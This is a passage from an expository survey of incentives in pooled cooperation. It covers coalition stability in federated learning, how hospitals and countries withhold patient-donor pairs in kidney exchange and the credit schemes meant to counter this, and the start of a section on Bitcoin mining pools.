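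Collaboration can also collapse when the owner with the most data leaves. *Collaboration Equilibrium in Federated Learning* (2021) describes a case in which each owner can learn only from those with more data. The owner with the most data gains nothing, so it leaves. The owner with the next most data then has nobody to learn from and leaves too, and this continues until everyone works alone.

### Personalised models

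An owner can average the joint model with its own, using whatever weights suit it best. For example, three owners with 25 samples each would double their error, from 0.4 to 0.8, by adopting a single joint estimate. If each instead gives its own estimate a weight of 71% and the joint one 29%, its error falls to 0.32. Donahue and Kleinberg show that, with the best weights, no owner gains by leaving the grand coalition to work alone.

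A group of owners may still gain by leaving the grand coalition together. Suppose three owners have 30 samples each and a fourth has 300. Each small owner's error is 0.333 if it trains alone, 0.280 in the grand coalition and 0.278 in a coalition of just the three small owners. The small owners would therefore leave, although the large owner wants them to stay.

This problem disappears if each owner can set a separate weight for every other member's model. An owner can then give an unhelpful partner little weight, so adding a member never does harm, and the grand coalition is best for everybody. In the example with four owners, the small owners' error falls to 0.269. However, each member's model must be available separately, which may reveal more about that member's data than an average would. Owners also need reasonable estimates of μ and σ² to choose their weights.

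### How far a stable partition can be from the best one

Donahue and Kleinberg (2021), in *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning*, return to the version with a single joint model and ask how much selfish choices increase total error. They define a partition's total error as the sum of the owners' errors, each multiplied by that owner's number of samples.

A simple procedure finds the optimum. It starts with the smallest owner, adds the others in order of size, and stops as soon as the next owner would increase its own error by joining. That owner and all larger ones work alone. Selfish choice gives the right stopping point because, when an owner with n samples that has been working alone joins a coalition with N samples, the total error changes by n(n + N)/N times the change in the owner's own error. The owner therefore wants to join exactly when joining lowers the total error.

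An owner that switches from one coalition to another ignores the loss to the members it leaves behind, so the optimum may not be stable. In Donahue and Kleinberg's example, a has 1 sample, b has 8 and c has 15:

| Partition | Error of a | Error of b | Error of c | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab and c | 2.69 | 1.136 | 0.667 | 21.78 |
| ac and b | 2.38 | 1.250 | 0.633 | 21.88 |
| abc | 1.83 | 1.253 | 0.670 | 21.92 |
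| All apart | 10 | 1.250 | 0.667 | 30 |

In the optimal arrangement, owners a and b train together and c trains alone. But a prefers to leave b and join c, and c prefers this too. Owner b then stays alone because joining the other two would slightly raise its error. The price of anarchy here is only 1.0045.

Donahue and Kleinberg prove that it can never exceed nine when coalitions may refuse newcomers, however many owners there are and however much data each has. The proof compares the worst error an owner can have in a stable partition with the best it could have in any partition:

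1. In a stable partition, nobody's error exceeds μ/n, because the owner could get that by working alone.
2. An owner with at least (μ + σ²)/(2σ²) samples, or 5.5 in the examples, can never get its error below half of μ/n. For an owner with fewer samples, the error can never fall below σ².
3. An owner with at least μ/(9σ²) samples therefore does at most nine times worse than it could in the optimum, since μ/n is then at most 9σ².
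4. An owner with even fewer samples may have partners with at least μ/(3σ²) samples in total. Noise then adds at most 3σ² to its error and bias at most 2σ², for a ratio of at most five. (Donahue and Kleinberg use a looser limit, which is enough for the proof.)
5. If its partners have less data than that, all such owners must be in one coalition, because otherwise somebody would want to switch. The cost of this single coalition is small enough to keep the total within the bound.

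The gap between 1.0045 and nine is wide, so the bound may be very pessimistic. It is still useful, because Donahue and Kleinberg show that putting everyone in the grand coalition, or leaving everyone alone, can be worse than the optimum by any factor.

### Paying owners by pairs

Owners in these games can't compensate each other. Hasan (2026), in *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning*, adds a coordinator that trains a separate model for each coalition, earns money from it and pays the owners. The surplus of coalition S is

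W(S) = (benefit from the model of S) − (the coordinator's costs) − (the members' own costs)

The coordinator reimburses each owner's costs, which include computing, energy and loss of privacy. It also pays each owner the sum of its pair values v(i,j) with the other members of its coalition, so an owner that works alone gets only its costs back. The pair values are symmetric, so the potential function described earlier guarantees a Nash-stable partition. If coalitions can refuse newcomers, they admit an owner only if its pair value with every member is zero or more.

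The coordinator must also be able to afford the payments. Since both members of a pair receive its value, the condition is

2 × [sum of v(i,j) over the pairs in S] ≤ W(S)

for every coalition S that could form. The coordinator keeps any difference between the two sides.

The money it keeps limits how much welfare selfish choices can destroy. Total welfare is what the owners gain plus what the coordinator keeps, and the owners' gains are twice the potential. Let O be the optimal partition and Q the one with the highest potential, which is stable. The owners gain at least as much in Q as in O, and the coordinator never makes a loss, so

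welfare of Q ≥ welfare of O − (what the coordinator would keep in O)

An example adapted from Hasan's proof shows how the loss arises. Owners 1 and 2 produce a surplus of 6 together and nothing alone. Owner 3 produces 4 alone but only 1 when paired with either of the others, and all three produce 8 together. The best partition leaves owner 3 alone, for a total of 10. The coordinator sets the pair value at 3 for owners 1 and 2 and at 0.5 for the other two pairs, which meets the budget condition for every coalition. But the coordinator keeps all 4 that owner 3 produces alone, so owner 3 joins the others to gain 1, and welfare falls to 8. The inequality guarantees only 6, and Hasan shows that similar cases come arbitrarily close to the guarantee.

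The optimum would be stable if the coordinator kept nothing from any coalition. For that to happen, every coalition's surplus would have to equal exactly twice the sum of its pair values, and an owner working alone would have to produce no surplus. Few real pools are likely to meet these conditions.

Keeping payments within budget does not by itself prevent a large loss, because the budget condition only sets an upper limit on payments. Suppose two owners could produce 100 together and ½ each alone. A coordinator that set their pair value at −1 would easily stay within its budget, but the owners would work separately and produce a total of 1.

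Even checking the condition can take a lot of work, because twenty owners can form more than a million coalitions and estimating the surplus of each may mean training a model for it. Hasan shows that a polynomial number of queries is enough if additional members bring diminishing returns and no pair value is negative. Diminishing returns are plausible when owners have similar data, but the assumption may not hold when one owner's data fills a gap in another's, which is often why they collaborate.

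### A test with images

Hasan preregistered a test of the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Each of the five instances had four owners, who each held between 800 and 3,200 images with a very uneven mix of categories. Hasan trained a small neural network 25 times for each of the 15 possible coalitions in each instance, or 1,875 runs in total. He used five runs per coalition to set the payments and the other 20 to check them. The benefit of a model depended on how far its accuracy exceeded the 10% expected from random guessing.

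Hasan could examine all 15 partitions because there were only four owners. In each of the five instances, exactly one partition was Nash-stable under the pair payments, and it was the optimum according to the estimated surpluses. The owners reached it in at most four moves from every starting point tested.

| Arrangement | Average welfare over five instances |
|---|---|
| Optimum | 20.72 |
| Pair payments | 20.72 |
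| Everyone alone | 20.12 |
| IFCA, an existing method that sorts owners into clusters | 18.23 |
| Grand coalition | 15.26 |

When coalitions instead divided their surplus equally, three of the five instances had no Nash-stable partition. In those three, every sequence of selfish moves that Hasan tried entered a cycle. The cycles probably follow the familiar pattern in which an owner with little to offer keeps joining one with more to offer, which then leaves.

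The result is modest because the optimum involved little collaboration. In three of the five instances, every owner worked alone, and in the other two, one pair collaborated while the other two owners worked alone. The payments mostly had to avoid encouraging bad coalitions, and average welfare was only 3% higher than with no collaboration.

The coordinator also kept nearly all of the surplus. In the three instances without any collaboration, the owners received nothing beyond their costs, and in the other two the coordinator kept 92% and 96% of the surplus. Equal splits give the owners the whole surplus, which is a much harder test of stability. The main version of Hasan's scheme assumes that owners gain nothing from working alone, so an owner that could earn money from its own model would have good reason to leave.

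To make payments more generous, Hasan allowed positive pair values up to fifty times as large, which reduced the coordinator's share to about half in the two instances with a productive pair. The optimal partition remained stable in one of these instances, but in the other it was 1.18 times as good as the best stable partition. In both, the payments exceeded the surplus when Hasan recalculated it from the 20 checking runs.

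The method also did worse when accuracy was worth only a fifth as much. In two instances, one owner could no longer cover its costs alone, so the model's assumptions did not hold. In the other three, the optimum was 1.04, 1.23 and 1.29 times as good as the best stable partition. The estimates were also less reliable. When Hasan resampled the training runs, the same partition came out best in only 30% to 55% of cases, compared with 69% to 100% in the main setting.

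### Contributing as little as possible

Hasan, like Donahue and Kleinberg, takes each owner's data as given. *One for One, or All for All* (Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2021) lets owners decide how many samples to contribute. Each owner wants to contribute as few samples as possible while getting a model that reaches a target accuracy on its own data. A set of contributions is stable if no owner could contribute less and still reach its target. It is envy-free if no owner could swap contributions with one who contributes less and still reach its target.

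Equal contributions are always envy-free, but a stable set of contributions may not exist. Blum and colleagues construct a case with three owners in a ring, each of which needs one sample, either its own or that of the owner before it. If any two contribute, all three have a sample they can use. But one of the two comes directly after the other, so it can stop contributing and use the other's sample. The owner before the remaining contributor then has no sample it can use.

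Even when stable contributions exist, they can be wasteful. Suppose one of k owners has data that overlap with everyone else's, while the others' data have nothing else in common. In the plan that needs the fewest samples, the central owner collects about √k, which are enough for everyone. But the central owner reaches its own target as soon as any of the others does, so it has no reason to collect more than they do. In a stable solution the others have to collect most of the samples, and the total is around k. With a hundred owners, that is on the order of 100 samples instead of 10.

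Blum and colleagues also measured the incentive to hold back data under federated averaging, the standard training method. Four owners, each with 1,600 training images of handwritten characters, wanted a model that was 70% accurate on their own data. When all four contributed all their images, every owner reached the target in each of 100 runs. An owner that contributed only a quarter of its images still had a 94% chance of reaching the target, though no owner could reach it alone with half its images or fewer. A different method, which asks less of owners that have already met their target, reduced that chance to 45%. Contributions under this method were therefore closer to stable, but not fully stable.

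A stable outcome is easier to guarantee when owners weigh accuracy against cost than when they insist on a fixed accuracy target. *Incentives in Federated Learning* proves that a stable outcome exists under mild assumptions and that owners can reach it by repeatedly choosing their best responses to one another. However, they may contribute very little data in that outcome.

### Rewarding data with accuracy

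*Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, 2022) models data owners who each incur a fixed cost per data point. An owner's net benefit is its model's accuracy minus its costs. If everyone receives the joint model regardless of contribution, only the owner with the lowest cost per data point collects any data, and it collects no more than it would have alone.

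For example, suppose a model trained on m points has an accuracy of 0.9 − 2/√m, and each point costs as much as 0.001 of accuracy is worth. An owner that works alone collects 100 points, because any further point would add less than it costs. Its model has an accuracy of 0.7 and its data costs 0.1, so its net benefit is 0.6. If ten such owners share a model and one of them can collect data very slightly more cheaply, that owner collects 100 points. The others collect nothing, because the shared model already has the accuracy at which they would have stopped.

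Karimireddy and colleagues propose giving each owner a model whose accuracy depends on how much data it contributes. An owner that contributes no more than it would have collected alone gets a model trained only on its own data. Each data point beyond that improves the owner's model by slightly more than enough to justify the cost of collecting it, until the model is as accurate as the joint one. The coordinator can lower a model's accuracy by training it on less data or adding noise. If owners respond as expected, they all contribute enough to receive the joint model, and the coordinator never has to lower anyone's accuracy.

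Under this rule, each of the ten owners in the example contributes about 261 points:

| Arrangement | Points collected | Accuracy | Net benefit of all ten owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alone | 1,000 | 0.70 | 6.0 |
| Joint model for everyone | 100 | 0.70 | 6.9 |
| Accuracy depends on contribution | 2,608 | 0.86 | 6.0 |
| Best total for the owners | 464 | 0.81 | 7.6 |

The rule collects 26 times as much data as unconditional sharing, but the owners are no better off than if they had worked alone. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this always happens, because the rule uses the whole gain from cooperation to extract more data. They argue that the gain goes to the people who use the resulting models. A government that wants safer self-driving cars might therefore impose such a rule on manufacturers. Owners designing a pool for themselves would prefer even the arrangement with free-riders.

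The rule is more attractive when a problem is too expensive for anyone to tackle alone. If data cost thirty times as much in the example, no owner would collect any, whether alone or with unconditional sharing. With rewards in accuracy, each owner could contribute about 26 data points and get a model with an accuracy of 0.78, just enough to cover the owner's costs. But an owner has nothing to gain by contributing if nobody else does, so it is also an equilibrium for nobody to contribute.

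### Sharing what can be copied

The Shapley value divides a fixed sum, but a coordinator can give every member a full copy of the model. Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025) propose a fairness rule for this situation in *A Mechanism for Mutual Fairness in Cooperative Games with Replicable Resources*. At least one member must get the full value of the coalition, and any two members must gain equally from each other's presence. The paper proves that only one set of rewards meets these conditions when owners outside the coalition keep the value of their own data.

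Suppose three owners have data worth 1, 2 and 3 alone, and these values add up when the data are pooled. If owners 1 and 2 cooperate, owner 2 gets a model worth the full 3, a gain of 1. Owner 1 must also gain 1, so it gets a model worth 2. Repeating this reasoning for the other coalitions gives rewards of 3, 5 and 6 in the grand coalition. Scaling up the Shapley value until the largest contributor gets the full 6 would instead give 2, 4 and 6, so the new rule gives the smaller contributors more.

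Both rules deliberately give some members a worse model, even though giving them a full copy would take no extra resources. Giving everyone the full model would produce a total benefit of 18 instead of 14 or 12, but nobody would have a reason to contribute. The rule of Filter and colleagues can also give members a good reason to refuse newcomers, if they are able to. In their example with four owners, one member's reward falls from 7 to 5 when an owner with similar data joins, because the coalition then needs that member less.

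### Choosing how much noise to add

Owners can also hold back by blurring their data. Differential privacy is a method of adding random noise so that a published result reveals little about any one contributor. Bassily, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels*, study owners that each have one data point, decide whether to join a single coalition and choose their own noise. In a coalition of k members, an owner's cost is

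σ²/k + (2/k²) × [sum of 1/ε² over all members] + c × ε

where σ² is here the variance of a single data point, ε is an owner's privacy setting and c is how much it cares about privacy. A smaller ε means more noise. Privacy costs may also rise or fall with the size of the coalition, but this version leaves that out. An owner that stays out has a cost of σ².

Each owner bears the full cost of its own loss of privacy but only a kth of the harm that its noise does to the group. It therefore chooses an ε that is too small by a factor of the cube root of k. Suppose σ² = 1 and c = 1/16:

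| Members | Cost to each if owners choose their own noise | Cost to each with the best common level |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 512 | 1.01 | 0.05 |

With eight owners, selfish choices lose part of the gain, but everyone is still better off than alone. With 512, the owners add so much noise that each would rather leave and use only its own data point, for a loss of 1. A common noise level would make the large coalition far more useful than the small one.

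Bassily and colleagues prove that this remedy works in general when there are many owners. If a coordinator sets one noise level for everyone and lets each owner decide whether to join, the total cost is within a constant factor of the optimum. Most of the damage comes from letting owners choose their noise levels, rather than from letting them leave. Cryptographic proofs can in principle confirm that an owner has added the agreed amount of noise.

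### False reports and rival members

Confirming that the data are real is harder. Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge that their rule would need a way to detect fake data. In the example with ten owners, one that submitted 261 worthless points at no cost would raise its net benefit from 0.60 to 0.86. If the fake points did not themselves harm the joint model, its accuracy would fall by only 0.2 percentage points, which a coordinator could easily miss. The problem is worse when anonymous strangers contribute, and systems that pay them have to score each update.

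An owner can also gain by exaggerating how much data it has. In the earlier example, three hospitals with 5 samples each have an error of 1.33 in the grand coalition. If one of them claims two and a half times as many samples as it has, the coordinator gives its estimate more weight. By Donahue and Kleinberg's general formula, its error falls to 1.11, while that of the other two rises to 1.78. The other two still do better than they would alone, so they have no reason to leave and may never notice. Hasan's coordinator likewise has to know each owner's costs, but the scheme gives owners no incentive to report them truthfully.

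These models also assume that owners don't mind helping each other. Two rival lenders with 5 samples each would both reduce their error from 2 to 1.5 by training together, but if borrowers choose the more accurate lender, neither gains a customer. A larger lender with 25 samples has even more reason to stay out, because admitting a small rival would reduce its own error only from 0.40 to 0.39, while the rival's would fall from 2 to 1.72. If coalitions competed with each other, the game would no longer be hedonic.

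## Hospitals that pool patients for kidney exchange

Unlike a dataset, which can train any number of models, a donated kidney can help only one patient. Many people with kidney failure have a relative or friend who is willing to donate but isn't a biological match. Two such patients may be able to swap donors, which is called kidney exchange. A patient and their incompatible donor form a pair, and a pool with more pairs offers more possible swaps.

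Hospitals decide which of their patient-donor pairs to submit to a shared pool. A hospital can stay in the pool, arrange swaps internally among the pairs that are easiest to match, and submit only the hard-to-match ones. This withholding is difficult to detect. Other hospitals also cannot buy the missing donors' kidneys, because almost every country forbids payment for organs.

### Easy and hard pairs

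Blood type makes some pairs much more useful than others. A type O donor can give to a patient of any blood type, but a type O patient can receive only from a type O donor. A pair with a type A patient and a type O donor, written A–O, is easy to match because the patient can accept a kidney of type A or O and the donor suits every blood type. An O–A pair is hard to match because its patient needs a type O donor and its own donor is type A. Exchange pools contain far more O–A pairs than A–O pairs, because most type A patients with a type O donor can simply take that donor's kidney. Tissue type also matters, and some patients have antibodies against nearly every donor.

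If O and A were the only blood types, a large pool could perform about

2 × (number of A–O pairs) + 1 × (number of A–A and O–O pairs) + 0 × (number of O–A pairs)

transplants, according to a model by Roth, Sönmez and Ünver. Each A–O pair counts twice because it also makes a transplant possible for an O–A pair. A hospital that swaps two A–O pairs with each other gets two transplants from them, while a large pool could get four.

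Hospitals usually perform all the operations in a swap at the same time, so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. A three-way exchange needs six operating rooms, and most programmes allow nothing larger. The alternative is a chain, which starts with a donor who has no particular patient in mind. That donor gives to a first patient, whose own donor gives to a second patient, and so on. These operations can happen on different days, because every patient receives a kidney before their donor gives one.

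### A best plan that hurts one hospital

*Free riding and participation in large scale, multi-hospital kidney exchange* (Ashlagi and Roth, 2014) gives an example with two hospitals. Hospital A has pairs a1 and a2, which can swap with each other. Hospital B has pairs b1 and b2, which can take part only in a three-way exchange with a1.

| Plan | Transplants for A | Transplants for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
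| a1 and a2 swap | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| a1, b1 and b2 exchange | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The two hospitals together can perform at most three transplants, but A would get only one of them and can perform two alone. Guaranteeing A its outside option of two therefore means one fewer transplant overall. If hospitals could divide transplants like money, A could take two of the three and B one, so B would gain and A would lose nothing. But the three-way exchange helps one particular patient at A and two at B, and B can't pass a transplant on to a2.

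The loss can be larger. Suppose A has three pairs that can exchange with one another only as a trio. Pair a1 could instead join an exchange with two pairs at B, and a2 could join one with two pairs at C. The best plan yields six transplants, two of them for A's patients. But A can perform three alone, and any plan that gives it three must use its internal exchange, which rules out the other two. The total then falls by half, to three. Ashlagi and Roth prove that this is the worst case when exchanges have at most three pairs. If the limit is k pairs, individual rationality can reduce the total to 1/(k − 1) of the maximum.

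When only two-way swaps are allowed, requiring individual rationality doesn't reduce the maximum number of transplants. A coordinator can start with the swaps that each hospital would make alone, and can always reach that maximum by rearranging and adding swaps without dropping any patient who already has a place.

### Why full submission is never completely safe

Even then, a hospital may gain by withholding. Suppose A has four pairs, B has three, and each pair can swap only with its neighbours in this row:

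b1 – a1 – a2 – a3 – b2 – b3 – a4

Three swaps are possible, so one of the seven patients must go without a transplant. That patient must be in b1, a2, b2 or a4 for each of the other six to swap with a neighbour.

- If the rule leaves out one of A's patients, A can withhold a1 and a2 and swap them internally. The best plan for the remaining pairs matches a3 with b2 and b3 with a4, so all of A's patients get a kidney.
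- If the rule leaves out one of B's patients, B can withhold b2 and b3. The best plan then matches b1 with a1 and a2 with a3, so all of B's patients get a kidney.

Whichever patient the rule leaves out, one of the hospitals has a reason to withhold patients. So no rule that maximises transplants can ensure that hospitals never gain by withholding. In this example, the total number of transplants stays the same if one hospital withholds, but if both do, only four patients get a kidney instead of six.

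Ashlagi and Roth credit the impossibility result to unpublished notes that Roth, Sönmez and Ünver wrote in 2007. They add that an individually rational rule that makes it safe for hospitals to submit all their patients can't guarantee more than half the maximum number of transplants, or more than 7/8 if the rule is randomized.

A hospital can also defect after submitting all its pairs. *Incentive-Compatible Kidney Exchange in a Slightly Semi-Random Model* (2021) points out that a hospital in the middle of a chain could pretend that its donor had backed out and use the kidney for one of its own patients. Donors rarely back out, so a hospital that reported this often would probably attract attention.

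### Guarantees cost little in large pools

These results describe the worst case. Ashlagi and Roth show that in a large pool, guaranteeing every hospital its outside option reduces the number of transplants very little, because many hard-to-match pairs compete for few places. Suppose a pool has 40 A–O pairs and 100 O–A pairs. About 60 of the O–A pairs will go without a transplant under any plan. The coordinator can give the 40 places to pairs whose hospitals could have matched them internally, and the total number of transplants stays the same.

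The main exception involves AB–O pairs. The best plan uses each one to help two hard pairs, one O–A and one A–AB, for three transplants in all. But the AB–O pair's hospital may be able to swap it internally with an O–AB pair, and honouring that swap means one fewer transplant. AB–O pairs make up about 1% of the pool, so the loss is at most about one transplant per hundred pairs. The proof assumes that each hospital is small compared with the pool and that most patients are not extremely sensitive to other people's tissue.

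Ashlagi and Roth also simulated pools with an average of ten pairs per hospital and exchanges of up to three pairs. The table shows the average number of transplants.

| Hospitals | Best plan | Best plan that guarantees outside options | Every hospital withholds what it can match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.4 | 51.7 | 44.8 |
| 12 | 64.2 | 63.4 | 55.3 |
| 14 | 76.7 | 75.9 | 66.2 |
| 16 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 76.9 |

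The guarantee costs less than one transplant, while withholding costs between 7 and 12.

A hospital with this guarantee may still withhold pairs. Suppose it has one A–O pair that it could match with either of two O–A pairs. It can submit the O–A pairs and keep the A–O pair in reserve. If the exchange finds a kidney for only one of the O–A pairs, the hospital matches the other with the A–O pair internally and performs three transplants in total.

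Ashlagi and Roth propose a lottery to discourage this. Each hospital first gets as many places for O–A pairs as it could have filled internally. The lottery then distributes the remaining places, and a hospital has one ticket for every O–A pair it submitted, including those that already have a place. The extra tickets reward it for submitting easy pairs. If the other hospitals have two A–O pairs and four O–A pairs, the hospital in the example can expect 2.60 transplants if it submits everything and 2.53 if it keeps the A–O pair. Ashlagi and Roth prove that in large pools no hospital can gain more than a negligible amount by withholding, as long as the others submit everything.

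### What American hospitals do

In *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (2019), Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues measured how much the United States loses because hospitals don't pool all their pairs. They obtained records of every American kidney transplant from January 2008 to early December 2014 and linked them to the records of the three largest exchange platforms by comparing blood types, tissue types, dates and locations. The largest platform is the National Kidney Registry (NKR).

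They found that 62% of exchange transplants took place within a single hospital, without any of the three platforms. Hospitals often used valuable donors poorly in these internal exchanges, giving 22.8% of the kidneys from type O donors to patients with other blood types, compared with 6.5% at the NKR. About half of the NKR patients who received these mismatched kidneys could accept almost no other donor, but very few of the hospitals' patients who did were in that position.

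The pairs that reached the NKR were unusually hard to match. In only 14% did the donor have a different, more useful blood type that the patient could accept, as when a type A patient has a type O donor. One would expect this if hospitals kept their easy pairs, but Agarwal and colleagues couldn't observe withholding directly because they had no record of all the pairs available to each hospital.

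To estimate the loss, they simulated the NKR day by day, using its registrations from 2012 to 2014. In the simulation, new pairs arrive, the matching program proposes exchanges, some proposals fail in medical review, and some patients leave because they die, become too ill or find a kidney elsewhere. Repeating the simulation with fewer or more arrivals showed how a pool's output depends on its size.

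| Pool | Donors per year | Transplants per donor |
|---|---|---|
| Median hospital | 9 | 0.16 |
| Hospital larger than 90% of the others | 27 | 0.29 |
| Largest hospital | 109 | 0.42 |
| NKR | about 530 | 0.51 |
| Pool twice the size of the NKR | about 1,070 | 0.55 |

If every hospital's donors had produced transplants at the NKR's rate, there would have been about 500 more transplants a year than the 800 that took place. This assumes that hospitals' own pools resemble the NKR's and that they match pairs equally well. Under much more cautious assumptions, the shortfall is still about 240 transplants a year. The table also suggests that two or three large pools would do almost as well as a single national one.

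Withholding easy pairs explains only part of the loss. Only 41% of the hospitals that performed exchanges used the NKR, and small hospitals were the least likely to join, although they have the fewest opportunities for internal swaps. A hospital that cared only about its own patients would at least submit the pairs it couldn't match. The fees and extra work probably deter many hospitals. The NKR charged about $10,000 a year plus $4,000 per transplant, and joining also meant more testing and paperwork. By one estimate, a transplant produces $1.1 million in total benefit, but the hospital receives only $100,000 to $160,000, which also has to cover the operation.

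### Rewarding hospitals for what their pairs make possible

When a hospital submits an easy pair, the platform has about an 80% chance of matching the patient. A hospital with two easy pairs that could swap with each other can therefore expect 1.6 transplants if it submits them and 2 if it arranges the swap itself. Withholding them is better for its own patients, even though the pool could have used those pairs to help others.

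Agarwal and colleagues propose to reward each submission by its marginal product, which is the number of additional transplants it makes possible in the existing pool. If f is the number of transplants and q(i) is the number of submissions of type i, the reward for a submission of type i is the rate at which f rises with q(i). The Shapley value would also count what a submission could add to much smaller pools.

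Marginal-product rewards often add up to more or less than the total available, as they did for the delivery firms. Their sum equals the total when doubling every type of submission doubles the number of transplants, and the NKR is large enough for this to be nearly true. Agarwal and colleagues prove that in this case marginal-product rewards lead to the best possible outcome for the hospitals.

They estimated marginal products by changing the number of submissions of each type in their simulation:

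| Submission | Chance of a match | Marginal product | Net points when matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type O donor without a patient | 0.93 | 1.74 | +1.88 |
| Type O donor, patient of another type | 0.82 | 1.24 | +0.52 |
| Type O donor, type O patient | 0.79 | 0.67 | −0.15 |
| Donor of another type, type O patient | 0.27 | 0.02 | −0.91 |
| Patient without a donor | 0.22 | −0.03 | −1.13 |

The second and third rows leave out patients whose bodies would reject a kidney from almost any donor. A hospital's only reward for a submission is currently the chance of a match, so hospitals get too little for the most useful submissions and too much for the least useful.

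The last column shows how a points system could correct this. A hospital earns points when the platform matches one of its submissions and spends one point for each of its patients who receives a kidney. Submitting alone earns nothing, because rewarding it would encourage sham submissions. To set the reward for a match, the platform divides the submission's marginal product by its chance of being matched, so that the average reward per submission equals the marginal product. Two matched pairs from the second row earn 1.04 points, enough for a transplant from the fourth row. Submitting two easy pairs is then worth about 2.5 transplants on average, more than the two the hospital could perform internally. Karma, the scheduler for shared computers, values every slice of memory equally, whereas here the reward depends on how much each submission helps the pool.

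Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correct rewards would add between 55 and 120 transplants a year, depending on how strongly hospitals respond. Because points alone would not recover most of the lost transplants, they also recommend that insurers subsidise the cost of taking part.

Another option is to require participation in a national programme, as Britain, Canada and the Netherlands do. But if a government bans internal exchanges and can't force hospitals to submit their pairs, some may stop arranging exchanges. In one example, a hospital values a transplant at $50,000 and can match 30% of its pairs internally, while the platform would match 50% of them. If submitting a pair costs more than $25,000, the hospital does no exchanges under the ban.

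### Points systems in use

The National Kidney Registry (NKR) already gives hospitals positive credits for registering easy pairs and negative credits for hard pairs, according to Benedek, Biró and colleagues in *Computing Balanced Solutions for Large International Kidney Exchange Schemes* (2021). The NKR's *2019 Q4 NKR Quarterly Report* (2021) ranks the hospitals that contributed most to the pool's "liquidity" and counts the matches that resulted. As far as Agarwal and colleagues knew, the NKR did not base its rewards on marginal products.

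The official American programme also uses points, but for a different purpose. According to OPTN's *KPD Priority Points*, the matching program chooses the exchanges with the highest total points. For example, it gives 125 points to a patient whose body would reject a kidney from at least 80% of donors. A later update, UNOS's *KPD system priority points updated*, was intended to help hard-to-match pairs in particular. This may help those patients, but it gives hospitals no additional reason to submit easy-to-match pairs. Experts at a 2012 conference had already noted that hospitals might be withholding these pairs.

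*The NTU Partitioned Matching Game for International Kidney Exchange Programs* (Csáji, Király and Mészáros-Karkus, 2024, revised September 2025) describes the American market as still fragmented and inefficient, with hospitals often submitting only their hard-to-match pairs.

### Credits between countries

Countries that pool their patients, like hospitals, must choose whether to share all their pairs or match some at home first. Austria and the Czech Republic carried out the first international exchange in 2016. As of 2025, the Nordic countries in the Scandiatransplant programme put all their pairs in one pool and run no national exchanges (Colley, Manlove and colleagues, *Complexity and Manipulation of International Kidney Exchange Programmes with Country-Specific Parameters*, 2025). Italy, Portugal and Spain first match as many pairs as they can at home and pool only the rest.

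Csáji and colleagues report that European countries often share only the patient-donor pairs they couldn't match at home, and that full cooperation could lead to many more transplants. Matching at home first guarantees each country at least as many transplants as it could arrange alone, but it removes the easy-to-match pairs from the international pool, just as a hospital's internal swaps remove them from a national pool.

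With a single pool, one country may do badly in a particular round. European programmes typically look for matches every three months, so a country that gets too little in one round can get more in the next. Benedek and colleagues study a credit system of this kind, limited to two-way swaps. In each round, a division rule such as the Shapley value sets every country's fair share of the transplants. Then

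target = fair share + credit from earlier rounds

new credit = target − transplants received

The coordinator chooses the plan closest to the targets from those with the maximum number of transplants. Credits therefore never reduce the number of transplants, and they always add up to zero.

In one of their examples, country 2 has two pairs that can swap with each other in the first round. Countries 1 and 3 have one pair each, and each of those pairs can swap with a different one of country 2's pairs. The best plan uses the two international swaps. In the second round, each country has one pair, and country 1's pair can swap with either of the others.

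| | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: fair share | 0.67 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| Transplants received | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Credit | −0.33 | +0.67 | −0.33 |
| Round 2: fair share | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Target | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Transplants received | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Credit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Country 2 could have performed two transplants alone in the first round. By sharing its pairs, it still got two and also earned a credit, which gave its patient priority over country 3's in the second round.

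Credits benefit a country only if it can eventually use them. Under another division rule, the nucleolus, country 1's fair share in the second round would be 2, although it has only one patient. If every later round were the same, its credit would grow by one each time and never help anyone.

This did not happen in any of the simulations by Benedek and colleagues, which covered six years and up to 15 countries. With 15 countries of equal size and Shapley shares, countries' transplants differed from their targets by only 0.52% in total. When the coordinator ignored the targets, the difference was over 13%. Pooling also helped small countries much more than large ones. With about 2,000 pairs divided among four countries, pooling raised total transplants from 1,124 to about 1,220. With the same pairs divided among 15 countries, it raised the total from 422 to about 1,210.

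Several countries might still leave together and form their own pool. Csáji and colleagues study this game, in which countries can't transfer transplants to each other. Its core is the set of plans that no group of countries could leave to the benefit of all its members. They show that with two-way swaps, if the core contains any plan, it contains one with the maximum number of transplants. The core can be empty with three or more countries, but they cite simulations with realistic data in which it always contained a plan.

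Countries could also misreport what their hospitals can handle. If hospitals A and B in the example were countries, A would get two transplants instead of one by saying that it can't take part in international exchanges. Colley and colleagues designed a rule under which a country never gains by reporting a lower capacity. It finds the best plan within each country first, then goes through the possible international exchanges in random order. In simulations, the rule produced 84% more transplants than separate national programmes, but 28% fewer than the best plan for a single pool.

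## Bitcoin miners that pool computing power

Pooling computers to mine Bitcoin mainly makes the members' income steadier. It barely changes their average income, whereas pooling patients makes more transplants possible.

Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central bank. Computers called miners record its transactions in batches, called blocks, and compete to add the next one. To win, a miner must find a number that meets a mathematical condition, and the only known method is trial and error. The winner collects new bitcoins and transaction fees, and the others get nothing. Every 2,016 blocks, the network adjusts the difficulty so that miners find one block every ten minutes on average. A miner's chance of finding the next block equals its share of the total computing power.

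A small miner working alone has little chance of finding a block. Miners worldwide made more than 10²¹ attempts per second in October 2026, according to NewsBTC's *Bitcoin Hashrate Reclaims One Zettahash As Mining Competition Rebounds* (2026). At that rate, a machine that makes 200 trillion attempts per second would find a block about once every 95 years on average. Failed attempts don't bring it any closer, so after 95 years without success, its expected wait would still be 95 years.

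A miner that expects to find λ blocks in some period has an income whose standard deviation is 1/√λ of the average. Over 30 days this gives:

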